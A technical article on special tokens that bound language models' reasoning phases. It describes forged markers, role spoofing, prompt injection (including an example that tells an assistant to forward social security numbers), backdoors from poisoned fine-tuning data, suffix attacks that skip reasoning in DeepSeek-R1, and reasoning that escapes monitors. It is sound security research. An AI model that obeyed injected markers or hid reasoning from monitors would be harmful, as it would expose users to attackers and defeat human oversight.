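# Reserved control tokens for reasoning phases: their effects on model security and controllability

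## How special tokens mark off a model's reasoning and answer

A reserved control token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model's developers set aside to mark structure, such as the start of a message or the end of the model's reasoning. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, in what is called the reasoning phase. Software has to find where this phase ends so that a chat window can show the answer and collapse or hide the reasoning. The boundary also affects the model's behaviour, because a model treats its own reasoning differently from a user's request or a web page it has opened. Anyone who can write the boundary can therefore influence the model to some extent, which makes the boundary a security concern as well as a formatting one.

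### From messages to token numbers

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that the model only continues this sequence. Training on a huge body of text produces a "base" model. Further training on text laid out as messages turns the base model into a chat model, and control tokens in that text show where each message begins and who sent it. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different layouts. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a marker for the speaker before every message. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

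The rules that turn a list of messages into the right sequence for a given model are its chat template. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 201*, documentation for a model-training service, follows a short exchange through this step for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Each message on the list has two fields, a role and a content. A system message, the standing instruction at the top, asks for one-sentence answers. The user asks for the longest-lived rodent species, the assistant names the naked mole rat, and the user asks a follow-up question. The stream ends like this:

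| Piece of the stream | Token numbers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-message marker | 248045 | Template |
| The word "user" | 846 | Template, from the role field |
| Line break | 198 | Template |
| "How do they live so long?" | 4199, 635, 781, 3756, 748, 1248, 30 | The user |
| End-of-message marker | 248046 | Template |
| Line break | 198 | Template |
| Start-of-message marker | 248045 | Template |
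| The word "assistant" | 74455 | Template |
| Line break | 198 | Template |
| Start-of-reasoning marker | 248068 | Template |
| Line break | 198 | Template |

The user wrote seven of these seventeen tokens. The role name is an ordinary word that becomes a label only when it directly follows a start-of-message marker. The last five tokens start the assistant's turn and its reasoning phase without closing either, so the most likely continuation is the model's own reasoning. Hugging Face warns that without such an opening, a model may continue the user's message.

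The model also outputs numbers. The tutorial builds a sample reply by hand, "They have efficient DNA repair and cancer-resistant cells.", which is ten tokens followed by 248046, the end-of-message marker that signals the model's output should stop. A parser then reverses the template's conversion, turning the numbers back into a message with the role "assistant", or flags the output as malformed if it breaks off without a clean ending. Models learn to write the end marker in training. In the tutorial's 100-token training example, only the 32 tokens that make up the final reply and its end marker count towards what the model learns to produce.

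The sample reply contains no reasoning, but when a reply does, the parser must also extract what Thinking Machines' *Rendering* calls the thinking block. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models. The *Reasoning Outputs* section of its manual shows that the application receives one field called "reasoning" and another called "content". The sample code for DeepSeek-R1 detects the end of the reasoning by checking the output for a single token number. This boundary affects tool calls, the requests by which a model runs a search or sends an email. vLLM looks for them only in the content field, so it ignores any call that the model drafts in its reasoning.

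### Text tags, reserved tokens and server-side fields

The simplest way to mark a reasoning phase is with a pair of tags spelled in ordinary characters, which the model learns to write like any other text. According to the French company Mistral, the first version of its Magistral reasoning models, 2506, used such tags, while versions 2507 and 2509 use control tokens. The model card for *Magistral Small 2509* gives two reasons for the change: the reasoning is easier to parse, and nobody can confuse the marker with the same string in a prompt. Under the old scheme, a user who pasted in a transcript of an earlier session would also have pasted in working tags.

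vLLM's sample code shows the parsing problem. It encodes the tag's text and keeps the first token ID, which identifies the tag if the vocabulary holds it as a single token. But if the tag is encoded as ordinary text, the first ID might represent only an opening bracket.

The second way is to use reserved tokens, as the Qwen model above does. Inkling, for which vLLM has a dedicated renderer, goes further and has no text template. The software converts its messages directly to token numbers, and the result has "no faithful text form", so an attacker has no official spelling to copy.

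A third approach keeps the reasoning in a structured field that only the provider's server can fill. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, describes a hidden chain-of-thought message that some models write before the final answer. Users and developers see at most a summary, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the reasoning may contain content that company policy would not allow in an answer. Developers may send developer, user and assistant messages, a list that does not include hidden reasoning. OpenAI's open models label each message with a channel, and Anthropic signs the thinking blocks that its Claude models return.

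Putting reasoning in a separate field does not by itself protect it. Qwen and Gemma models also have a reasoning field, and anyone who calls them through Hugging Face's software can write freely into it. The third kind is protected because the server does not accept reasoning from outside. A separate field also does not replace tokens, because the server has to place the field's contents in the same stream as everything else before the model can use them.

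### Why a reserved token should be impossible to forge

People can type the characters of a marker, so the scheme's security depends on whether software converts those characters into ordinary tokens or into the marker's reserved token. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and adds an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. In that model's vocabulary, the marker for the assistant's turn is token 32001, but the same characters in untrusted text should become six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. The repeated number is the vertical bar on either side of the word. A sequence like this, spelled like a marker but made of ordinary tokens, is a fake marker. Willison adds that many programs fail to make this distinction and give the model the real marker.

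Karpathy compares the result to SQL injection, an attack on websites. A vulnerable site builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark and then a command, the quotation mark ends the data early and the database executes the rest. Sites prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Encoding typed markers as ordinary tokens does the same for language models, because only the template can then insert real special tokens.

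The choice falls to the tokenizer, the component that turns characters into numbers, and the tokenizer runs on the server. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out how little of this anyone can see from outside. The start-of-message marker of Qwen3 has twelve characters, which reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and the request and the audit log show the same string either way. Software differs in what it does by default:

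- vLLM passes a marker inside a tool's output to the model as the reserved token.
- Hugging Face's tokenizers have had an option since August 2023 that splits such text into ordinary tokens. It covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the ones that enclose tool output.
- OpenAI's tokenizer library raises an error when it meets text that spells a special token. A comment in the code, a copy of which GeneNetwork hosts, explains that such tokens can "trick a model" into unwanted behaviour.

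A database follows a fixed grammar, so data sent separately from commands can't become a command, however it is spelled. A language model, by contrast, has only what it learned in training. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, observe that the correct rule for telling who wrote a passage is simple enough for a two-layer network: find the most recent reserved token and read the role name after it. But a model can also rely on the passage's style, or on anything that resembles a marker, and these shortcuts also give almost perfect results on normal training conversations. Unless the training data includes forgeries, training does not favor the correct rule. A fake marker may therefore work even when the tokenizer has correctly encoded it as ordinary text.

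Real markers are likely to be stronger than ordinary tokens that spell the same thing, and Zhan and colleagues suggest why. Each token number selects a vector, a list of values that training adjusts. In the later stages of training, reserved markers occur only at boundaries between messages, so their vectors can come to signal that a new turn with new instructions has begun. Ordinary tokens lack this signal, so the model has to infer the boundary from the text.

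### Who can write what

Four parties put text into the stream, and some have much more control over it than others. The operator runs the model and controls the template, the tokenizer and the settings, and so can place any token anywhere, including in the middle of the model's output. For example, vLLM's thinking budget counts tokens from the start of the reasoning and, at a set limit, forces the model to produce the end marker, with a short transitional phrase before it if the operator wants one.

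Developers who build applications on someone else's model send it messages through an API (a programming interface), which still gives them considerable control. OpenAI lets developers send assistant messages that the model never wrote, so they can invent the model's side of the conversation so far. Some servers, such as vLLM, allow more control. In vLLM, template settings in a single request override the operator's defaults, so a client can turn reasoning back on after the operator has turned it off for everyone.

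Developers can often also write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefill. Hugging Face's software does this by removing the end-of-message token from the last assistant message, so that the model continues that message instead of starting a new one. For example, a developer who wants JSON can supply the opening bracket and the first field name. With a reasoning model, the effect depends on where the prefill is placed. Text in the answer field closes the reasoning block before the model writes anything, and the model cannot reopen it. If the text is in the reasoning field instead, the block stays open and the model continues reasoning that somebody else began. Prefilling is common enough that one of Hugging Face's standard tools by default treats any conversation ending in an assistant message as a prefill.

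Users control the content of their own messages, and the application attaches the role label. The label correctly identifies the channel a message came through, but it can mislead about who wrote the text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an instruction for the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The whole article, including that instruction, is labeled as user text.

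The fourth party is a stranger who wrote a web page, email or shared document that an agent (a model that calls tools during a task) reads through a tool. Zhan and colleagues define this attacker narrowly, as someone who controls the characters of one tool result but has no access to the system prompt, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server's configuration. Instructions hidden in such text are called a prompt injection.

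Operator, developer and user are roles, and one person may hold several. Somebody who runs an open-weight model on a home computer holds all three and has no need to forge a marker, because forgery is useful only when the roles belong to different people with different rights.

### The ranking of roles

Those rights follow from the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that model makers train their models to apply when instructions conflict. OpenAI's version starts with fixed "root" rules that no message can override, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages, user messages, and then guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool output, quoted text and the assistant's own messages rank last and have no authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. The assistant refuses a request for help with a bomb because a hard rule forbids it, but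 it fulfills a request for a mocking roast because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. Authority can also be delegated. If a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki, the wiki gains authority, and so does anyone who has tampered with it.

The model's own messages have no formal authority in this order, but a model writes its reasoning in order to act on it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) therefore treats reasoning as a separate role, one whose conclusions the model accepts and carries out. An attacker who can pass text off as a user message gains a user's rights, but one who can pass it off as the model's reasoning may gain more, because a model evaluates a request before complying, whereas reasoning looks like an evaluation that has already been made. Ye and colleagues point out that an attacker can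 exploit this by imitating the style of reasoning, even though the provider controls the tags.

The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends on how the goal is defined. InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that read poisoned tool output, counts a success when the agent calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo, which runs complete tasks, counts one only when the harmful result has occurred. Edelman and colleagues also measure how often a model carries out the same instruction when it really comes from the user and compare the two rates, because if the model would refuse the instruction from anyone, its refusal can't be used to judge whether the disguise worked. Rates from different experiments are seldom comparable without checking how each experiment defined success and whether it made this comparison.

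How useful a marker is in a particular system depends on whether an outsider can forge it, whether the operator can steer the model with it, and whether a monitor can rely on it. Forging it means either getting a real reserved token past the tokenizer or getting the model to accept a fake. The operator can steer with it if opening, closing or skipping the reasoning phase changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. A monitor is a person or program that reads the reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour. It can rely on the markers only if the parser is correct and the text between them is the model's own and contains the reasoning that matters.

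## DeepSeek-R1: skipping the reasoning with an empty thinking block

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes its reasoning between a start marker and an end marker before answering. Anyone who controls the token stream can insert both markers, with nothing between them, before the model writes anything, and the model then usually answers at once. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues named this the "unthinking vulnerability" in their 2025 workshop paper *To Think or Not to Think*. In their first example, the model has to count the occurrences of the letter r in "strawberry". It writes more than 300 tokens and answers three when given an ordinary prompt, but writes just over ten tokens and answers two after an empty thinking block.

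### Why the model skips ahead

The formal definition needs a few symbols. Let x be the question, S and E the start and end markers, T the reasoning and A the answer. An ordinary output is S T E A. A model has the vulnerability if, for any question x, forcing S and E into the stream after the question makes the model leave out T and go straight to A:

π(y | x ⊕ S ⊕ E) → A, with T = ∅

Here π is the model, understood as a probability distribution over possible outputs y, and ⊕ joins two stretches of text.

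The effect follows from the way a language model generates text. The probability of each token depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole output is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In the examples that taught R1 its format, the answer comes right after the end marker, so once the marker appears, the most likely continuation is the start of an answer. The token stream contains no record of who wrote each token, so a marker from the template has the same effect as one from the model. Zhu and colleagues took the idea from jailbreaks that force a reply to begin with words of agreement, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow.

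To test it, they edited the chat templates of seven open models so that every reply began with an empty thinking block. Four were small DeepSeek-R1 versions built on Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They did not test the full R1, which has 671 billion. The other three models were Light-R1-7B-DS, Open-R1-7B and QwQ-32B. All seven were tested on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

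Four models skipped their reasoning every time, and the other three did so in 90% to 93% of cases, slightly short of the definition's "any question". Output length and accuracy each fell by about 78% on average, with individual drops between 63% and 97%. These drops are relative, so a model that solved 57% of the problems would solve about 12% after a 78% drop.

This version of the attack requires either the operator's control over the template or a server that accepts prefill from developers. For an operator, skipping the reasoning is mainly a setting that lowers accuracy, but it becomes an attack when someone else can trigger it.

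R1 also skips its reasoning without any interference. DeepSeek added a note to the model's page warning that the R1 series tends to write an empty thinking block in response to certain queries. About a week after the release, the company changed the template so that it opens the block for the model. The model can no longer leave the block unopened, but anyone can still close it immediately. When Zhu and colleagues added only the end marker to the new template, the 1.5-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 98.7% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with 99.2% under the old template.

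### What an outsider would need

Asking R1 models to skip their reasoning rarely works. Zhu and colleagues told two small R1 models to answer without thinking and to start with an empty thinking block, and the models did so 2.5% and 3.4% of the time. A plainer request in an earlier version of the work, *BoT* (2025), never worked on the R1 models or QwQ but worked 56.2% of the time on Marco-o1, another open reasoning model.

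The two attacks that work, which the paper calls Breaking of Thought, make the model write the empty block itself. One plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. The attacker slips examples into the data that somebody uses to fine-tune the model, each with the trigger phrase after the question and a reply that has no reasoning. The other attack leaves the model unchanged. It uses an automated search to find a string of odd-looking text that, when added to the end of a question, makes an empty block the most probable start of the reply. The search needs the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the attacker can also run it on related models and hope that the string works on the target.

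| Method | Access it requires | Reasoning skipped on MATH-500 | Reasoning skipped on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited template | Control of the template | 99.2% (one model) | 90–100% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A way to add training examples | 97.6–100% | 90–100% |
| Suffix for a single question | The target's weights | 86.2–100% | 73.3–100% |
| One suffix for many questions | The target's weights | 91.6–98.0% | 83.3–96.7% |
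| Suffix from related models | Weights of two models in the same family | 75.2–94.2% | 73.3–83.3% |
| Request in the prompt | None | 2.5–3.4% | No figure |

In a talk on *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, Wu described the suffix attack as the easier of the two because it does not alter training. That is true for an attacker who has the weights. The search also became harder as the models grew. On MATH-500, it took at least 8 steps on the smallest R1 model and 170 on the 32-billion-parameter one. The transfer results threaten closed models less than the term "black-box" suggests, because the attacker worked from related models that shared the target's markers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has to know the markers, and that they could not apply the attack to closed models such as OpenAI's o1.

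It is also unclear who would use a suffix, since users who add one to their own question only make the answer worse. An attacker would have to get it into somebody else's prompt, and the experiments tested it only at the end of the question. The backdoor avoids this problem because its main trigger in the experiments was an everyday question that users might well type on their own. Without the trigger, the models reasoned normally at least 96% of the time, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

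Encoding typed markers as ordinary text is no protection against either attack, because the marker comes from the model.

Accuracy falls more on harder problems. In the backdoor experiment, it fell by 22% to 34% on MATH-500 for seven of the eight models, and by 71% to 90% on the harder AIME problems for all eight. The models can still work through a problem briefly in the answer, but they sometimes do so badly. One problem was to count the ways to seat seven people at a round table so that no two of three named people are neighbours. After a suffix had suppressed its reasoning, the smallest R1 model set out several steps but excluded only the arrangements in which all three sit together. It answered 576 instead of 144.

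Existing defences against backdoors did poorly. A filter that looks for out-of-place words caught 7% of the prompts with the everyday trigger. A scanner for backdoored models did not reliably identify any infected model, and further training on 50 clean examples had almost no effect. Suffixes are easier to disrupt. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to several copies of a prompt, reduced their success from 97% to between 4% and 23% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 100% to between 14% and 85% on the smallest one. It needs ten runs for every prompt, which takes a lot of compute for a model that writes thousands of tokens each time.

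### Training the shortcut away, or using it

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train models not to skip their reasoning after an empty thinking block. Their method, thinking recovery alignment, fine-tunes a model on replies that start with an empty block and an answer that breaks off at a random point, then continue with a new block containing the full reasoning and a complete answer. The rest of the data consists of normal examples. The training is meant to stop the model from treating an empty block as a reliable sign that an answer comes next.

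The method helped only a little. On the smallest R1 model, the training lowered the success rate from 100% to 71.2% for the edited template, 76.8% for the suffix and 98.2% for the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the flaw is inherent in current reasoning models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) later reported that newer Qwen models largely ignore an inserted end marker and reason anyway, which counts against that conclusion.

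Removing the shortcut also takes it away from operators, who may want it to save money. Reasoning models often keep generating paid tokens long after they have found an answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) lists the closed block, under the name NoThinking, as a standard baseline for saving tokens, along with FlashThink, which uses a second model to decide for each question whether to skip the reasoning.

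Monitoring of Thought, which Zhu and colleagues built on the same effect, can also end a model's reasoning partway through. A separate monitor model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in their tests, first judges whether the question needs reasoning. If it doesn't, the software inserts an empty block. Otherwise, the monitor reads the reasoning so far every 200 tokens, and once it judges that there is enough, the software inserts the end marker and the model moves on to its answer. The method needs no retraining and works on any model that responds to its markers, provided the operator can insert them.

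On the four small R1 models, total output fell by 69% to 74% on MATH-500 and by 55% to 69% on AIME, and accuracy rose slightly in every case. The estimated cost per AIME problem, including the monitor, fell by 41% to 57%. That estimate charges all four models at DeepSeek-R1's price of $2.19 per million tokens, although a model with 1.5 billion parameters is much cheaper to run. By the paper's figures, the monitor cost $0.0028 per problem on that model and saved about 9,000 tokens, so it would cost more than it saved if the model's tokens were priced below roughly 31 cents per million. A simpler version needs no second model. It closes the block once phrases that signal second thoughts have appeared often enough, and it also shortened the output considerably without reducing accuracy.

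When its reasoning is stopped early, the model does much of the work in its answer. With the monitor on, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 654 tokens of reasoning and 5,241 tokens of answer per AIME problem. A person or program that read only the thinking block would miss most of what the model wrote.

One of the paper's examples of a well-timed stop ends in a wrong answer. The problem asks for the sum of 1/(j+k)³ over all positive whole numbers j and k, in terms of p (the sum of 1/k²) and q (the sum of 1/k³). When the monitor closed the block, the model had just worked out that n − 1 pairs add up to each number n. One more step gives p − q, about 0.44, but the model answered q(p − 1), about 0.78, and the paper marks this as correct. The overall accuracy figures suggest that such errors are not typical, but the example shows that a monitor can stop the reasoning one step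 too soon.

The safety version of the system looks for dangerous content instead of wasted effort. Across three collections of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 34.5–86% to 0–10%, depending on the model and the collection. This is a large drop, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the monitor's judgment from that of the marker. A program that recognised the same requests and returned a fixed refusal might have done as well. Zhu and colleagues also give no refusal rate for harmless requests. One of the stops they present as a success involved a thriller scene in which a secret agent defuses a bomb at an airport.

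### When the answer field comes back empty

The full R1 has another fault at the same boundary, where it reasons but gives the user no answer. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found it in *Process or Result?* while testing whether models notice errors in reasoning they are given. They took R1's own solutions to arithmetic problems, changed digits in the results and gave the text back to the model with the question. R1 often adopted the wrong number. On some word problems it stopped after reasoning and left the answer empty, which the researchers called "thinking stopped".

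Cui, Cai and Wang (2025) showed in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* that R1's own unaltered reasoning about a simple sum, pasted in as a prompt, can be enough to produce an empty answer. They needed 1.25 tries on average to find a text that worked. They then had another model shorten these texts to about 60% of their length, and the shortened texts about subtraction problems still produced an empty answer in 65.33% of attempts. An attacker who can add such text to a prompt can stop an application from answering, without making the model write anything harmful.

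Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, found a related fault, which they call reasoning token overflow. If the end marker appears while R1 is still reasoning, the server stops filling the reasoning field and puts the rest of the reasoning in the answer field. The faults differ in what the application receives:

| Fault | Reasoning field | Answer field |
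|---|---|---|
| Unthinking | Empty | A quick answer |
| Thinking stopped | Full reasoning | Empty |
| Reasoning token overflow | Cut short | The rest of the reasoning |

The two teams disagree about why the answers are empty. Cui, Cai and Wang suspected that the model writes the end marker too early. When they moved the pasted reasoning from the user's message to the start of the model's own turn, the model often continued it, wrote an end marker and then gave a normal answer. From this they inferred that the pasted text makes the marker too likely. On their account, the model ends its reasoning immediately and writes the answer, but the server labels that answer as reasoning and leaves the answer field empty.

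Cui and Zuo argue that the marker is missing altogether, and they give three pieces of evidence:

- They induced the model to write the marker early. The result was overflow, with a short reasoning field and a full answer field, which is the opposite of what happens when thinking stops.
- They set a very low limit on the length of the answer. The length of the reasoning hardly changed, as one would expect if the text in the reasoning field really is reasoning and not a misfiled answer.
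- They took the reasoning from runs that had failed and asked the model to continue it. The model wrote nothing more. When they added the end marker to the same text, it wrote a coherent answer.

The third test is the most convincing, because it changes only the marker and restores the answer. It also explains what Cui, Cai and Wang saw, because they had the model continue the pasted prompt, while Cui and Zuo had it continue the reasoning it had written in response to that prompt. According to the later paper, the pasted text leads the model to end its turn without closing the block. However, both teams used DeepSeek's API and saw only the fields the server returned. Since R1's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could run the model and log the raw token IDs to check whether it writes an end-of-message token where the end-of-reasoning token should be.

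An end marker in an empty block makes the small R1 models answer, but in the overflow fault the full R1 continues to reason after writing one. The marker itself may partly explain the difference. The string that triggered the overflow on DeepSeek's official service becomes eleven ordinary tokens in DeepSeek's published tokenizer, so it may have been a fake marker that the model wrote as text and the server's parser treated as real. Only the first occurrence triggered the parser, and later ones appeared in the answer as visible text, which fits this explanation. The same string had no effect on R1 on Tencent Yuanbao and Volcano Engine, where a different marker did, so a marker's effect depends partly on whose software is serving the model.

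Overflow also takes less injected text to cause. Attacks that stop the thinking need more than 2,000 tokens on average. Cui and Zuo shortened one to 723 tokens, but it stopped working when a genuine user request came before it. Their overflow attack needs 109 tokens. It gives the model a vague, difficult problem so that the spilled reasoning fills the answer field up to its length limit. In the most favourable settings, 96.33% of replies did not contain the correct answer to the user's question. An application can easily detect an empty reply and try again, but a long, irrelevant one may pass for an answer. Spilled reasoning could also trigger actions on servers that check only the answer field for tool calls, since a call the model had merely drafted would look like a real one.

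Cui, Cai and Wang found that beginning the model's turn with a single space effectively prevented the empty answers. Cui and Zuo suggest catching overflow by searching the output for a stray end marker. They also propose telling the model in the system message to ignore such markers, but give no measurements for this.

### Later DeepSeek models

According to NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek's updated R1-0528, operators no longer have to force the start marker to make the model think. This suggests that the model rarely skips its reasoning unprompted, though the page gives no figures.

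In newer models, skipping the reasoning is an official mode. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as a hybrid with thinking and non-thinking modes. DeepSeek (2026) released V4 on April 24, 2026, with a "non-think" mode and two levels of reasoning. In the non-think mode, according to a copy of the encoding guide on Hugging Face, the end-of-thinking marker directly follows the assistant-turn marker, without a start marker. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* shows the same format. This is almost the same edit that Zhu and colleagues made to R1's template. DeepSeek's API used this format to offer what looked like two models. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) found that the service's "chat" and "reasoner" names both led to V4-Flash.

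An operator who closes the block on V4 is therefore using the model as its makers intended. It is unclear whether outsiders can still cause the same switch with poisoned data or a suffix. There appear to be no published tests of either attack, the thinking-stopped fault or overflow on V3.1 or V4. V4 comes with scripts instead of the usual editable template, and DeepSeek explains that they also parse the model's output, which they receive as text rather than token IDs. If the parser splits that text at the first end marker, a marker that the model only quotes could end the reasoning field too soon.

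## Qwen3: turning the reasoning on and off

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, in April 2025. Alibaba had previously offered separate models for quick answers and reasoning, but Qwen3 does both. Alibaba documents the empty thinking block, which made DeepSeek-R1 skip its reasoning, as a setting in Qwen3. Qwen3 can therefore be used to test how well phase markers control a model when its developers intended them as controls.

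### A switch in the template and a switch in the message

Qwen's *Quickstart* guide describes a hard switch and a soft switch for reasoning. The hard switch is a template setting called enable_thinking, on by default. When a developer turns it off, the template writes an empty thinking block at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model goes straight to its answer.

The soft switch is a flag, /think or /no_think, in a system or user message. It is ordinary text that the model learned to follow in training. After /no_think, the model generates the empty thinking block itself. If a conversation contains several flags, the model follows the latest one.

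An operator can use the hard switch to force reasoning off but has no setting that forces it on. According to AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B*, a copy of the model card, typed flags (the soft switch) have no effect when the hard switch is off. When it is on, every reply contains a thinking block, but a typed flag can leave the block empty.

The scores of the largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) give an idea of what is at stake:

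| Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 95.6 | 96.1 |

### Training both modes into one model

Alibaba first taught the model to reason by fine-tuning it on long worked solutions and then using reinforcement learning. The next stage, "thinking mode fusion", fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The model itself had written the examples with reasoning. The examples without reasoning covered tasks such as coding, translation and role-play, and each had /no_think in the prompt and an empty thinking block in the reply, so both kinds of reply had the same layout.

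Some reasoning examples had no flag, so the model learned to reason by default. Longer conversations had several flags at random points, and the replies followed the last one. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for responding to the flags and using the markers correctly.

Only the two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through fusion, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). The six smaller models learned to switch modes by imitating the flagships' replies in both modes. Qwen3's training data contains examples of an empty reasoning block followed by an answer, whereas in R1 that sequence was a by-product of the format.

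### Enforcing a budget by closing the block

Operators can also stop the reasoning partway. Like vLLM's thinking budget, Qwen's sample code adds the end marker after a set number of tokens. Before the marker, it inserts a sentence in the model's voice saying that time is short and the model must answer now. Alibaba did not train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes this ability as a side effect of fusion.

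The added sentence stays in the thinking block, so a monitor that reads the block has to know that the operator wrote it.

A reasoning budget closes the reasoning block early and leaves room for an answer, whereas a limit on the whole output can cut the model off before it answers. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 output tokens per problem. The model solved 87.5% with reasoning off and 18.0% with it on, because 98.6% of the reasoning replies hit the limit. The few reasoning replies that finished were all correct.

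Some small models practically need a budget. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another language model, reports that the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often failed to write the end marker. Mellum2's developers had vLLM force the marker after 32,000 tokens.

A tight budget can remove much of the benefit of reasoning. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models had to defuse a simulated bomb. Teams running the newer Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 games with reasoning off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with reasoning off, the capped setting reduced the number of games that ran out of time from 75 to 41, but games lost to a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. Qwen recommends setting budgets above 1,024 tokens and using the hard switch to turn reasoning off.

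### Who can reach the switches

The operator can set the hard switch, as can developers on servers such as vLLM that accept template settings in a request, but someone typing into a chat window cannot. Anyone whose text ends up in a user message can use the soft switch. Its flag is ordinary text, so it passes through even a tokenizer that correctly neutralises typed markers.

A user can therefore type /think and make a developer pay for reasoning that the system message had turned off. A /no_think hidden in a document that a user pastes in could turn reasoning off and make the answer worse. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* mentions flags only in system and user messages, so developers would have to test whether a flag in a tool's output works. A developer who never wants reasoning can use the hard switch, but one who always wants it, perhaps because a monitor reads it, has to strip the flags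 from incoming text.

Later releases mostly closed this route. In July 2025 Alibaba split Qwen3 into Instruct and Thinking models. The Instruct models write no thinking block, although Qwen notes that they may still work step by step on complex tasks. The Thinking models always reason, and their template opens the block for them. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, combined the modes again but does not officially support the typed switch, according to its model card. Developers turn reasoning off through an API parameter instead.

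Qwen3.8 followed in August 2026. The 27-billion-parameter version lets developers turn reasoning off for each request or choose among three levels of effort. The open flagship, with 2.4 trillion parameters, always reasons, but Alibaba's hosted version can answer without reasoning.

On Qwen3.5, an empty reasoning block gives exactly the same prompt as the official "off" setting. On Qwen3.8-27B, the reasoning prompt also has a line that sets the reasoning effort. When *S1Arena-MM* (2026) kept that line and closed the block immediately, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with the official setting. That range covers Qwen3.8-27B and several Gemma models with a similar extra flag.

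Operators can also let message text control the reasoning again by changing the chat template. *Enhanced Chat Template for Qwen3.6*, a community template on Hugging Face, adds a toggle that works from any message. If "any message" includes tool results, text from a web page could switch the reasoning on or off.

Qwen3.5's template left old reasoning out of the conversation history, but Qwen3.8 keeps it by default so that an agent doesn't have to repeat work. In the sample code, the application stores the reasoning and adds it to the message list for the next request. A client can therefore edit the reasoning before sending it back, which changes what the model appears to have concluded earlier.

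### Reasoning that moves into the answer

With reasoning off, Qwen3 still does some of its reasoning in the answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model that has no reasoning mode. They measured output length and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which reasoning models tend to write when they reconsider a step. The older model wrote none of these words.

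| Test | Tokens, older model | Tokens, Qwen3-8B off | Tokens, Qwen3-8B on | Reconsidering words, off | Reconsidering words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 703 | 958 | 4,384 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME 2024 | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 | 616 | 66,152 |

The switch removes about 99% of these words and between 64% and 82% of the length, so the leak is small compared with what the switch suppresses. Wang and colleagues also had a judge model read answers from three Qwen3 models with reasoning off, and the judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers. These figures make the leak look worse than it is, because the example prompt tells the model to reason step by step, so the user asked for some visible working. The judge's published results also include no figure for the older model.

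Their own training runs allow a cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned the same base model once on direct answers only and once on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning. On MATH-500, the direct-only model wrote 430 tokens per answer, used no reconsidering words, and was 53% accurate. The mixed model, with reasoning off, wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, used 64,622 reconsidering words in total, and was 77% accurate. On AIME, the mixed model used only one such word, so the leak depends heavily on the questions.

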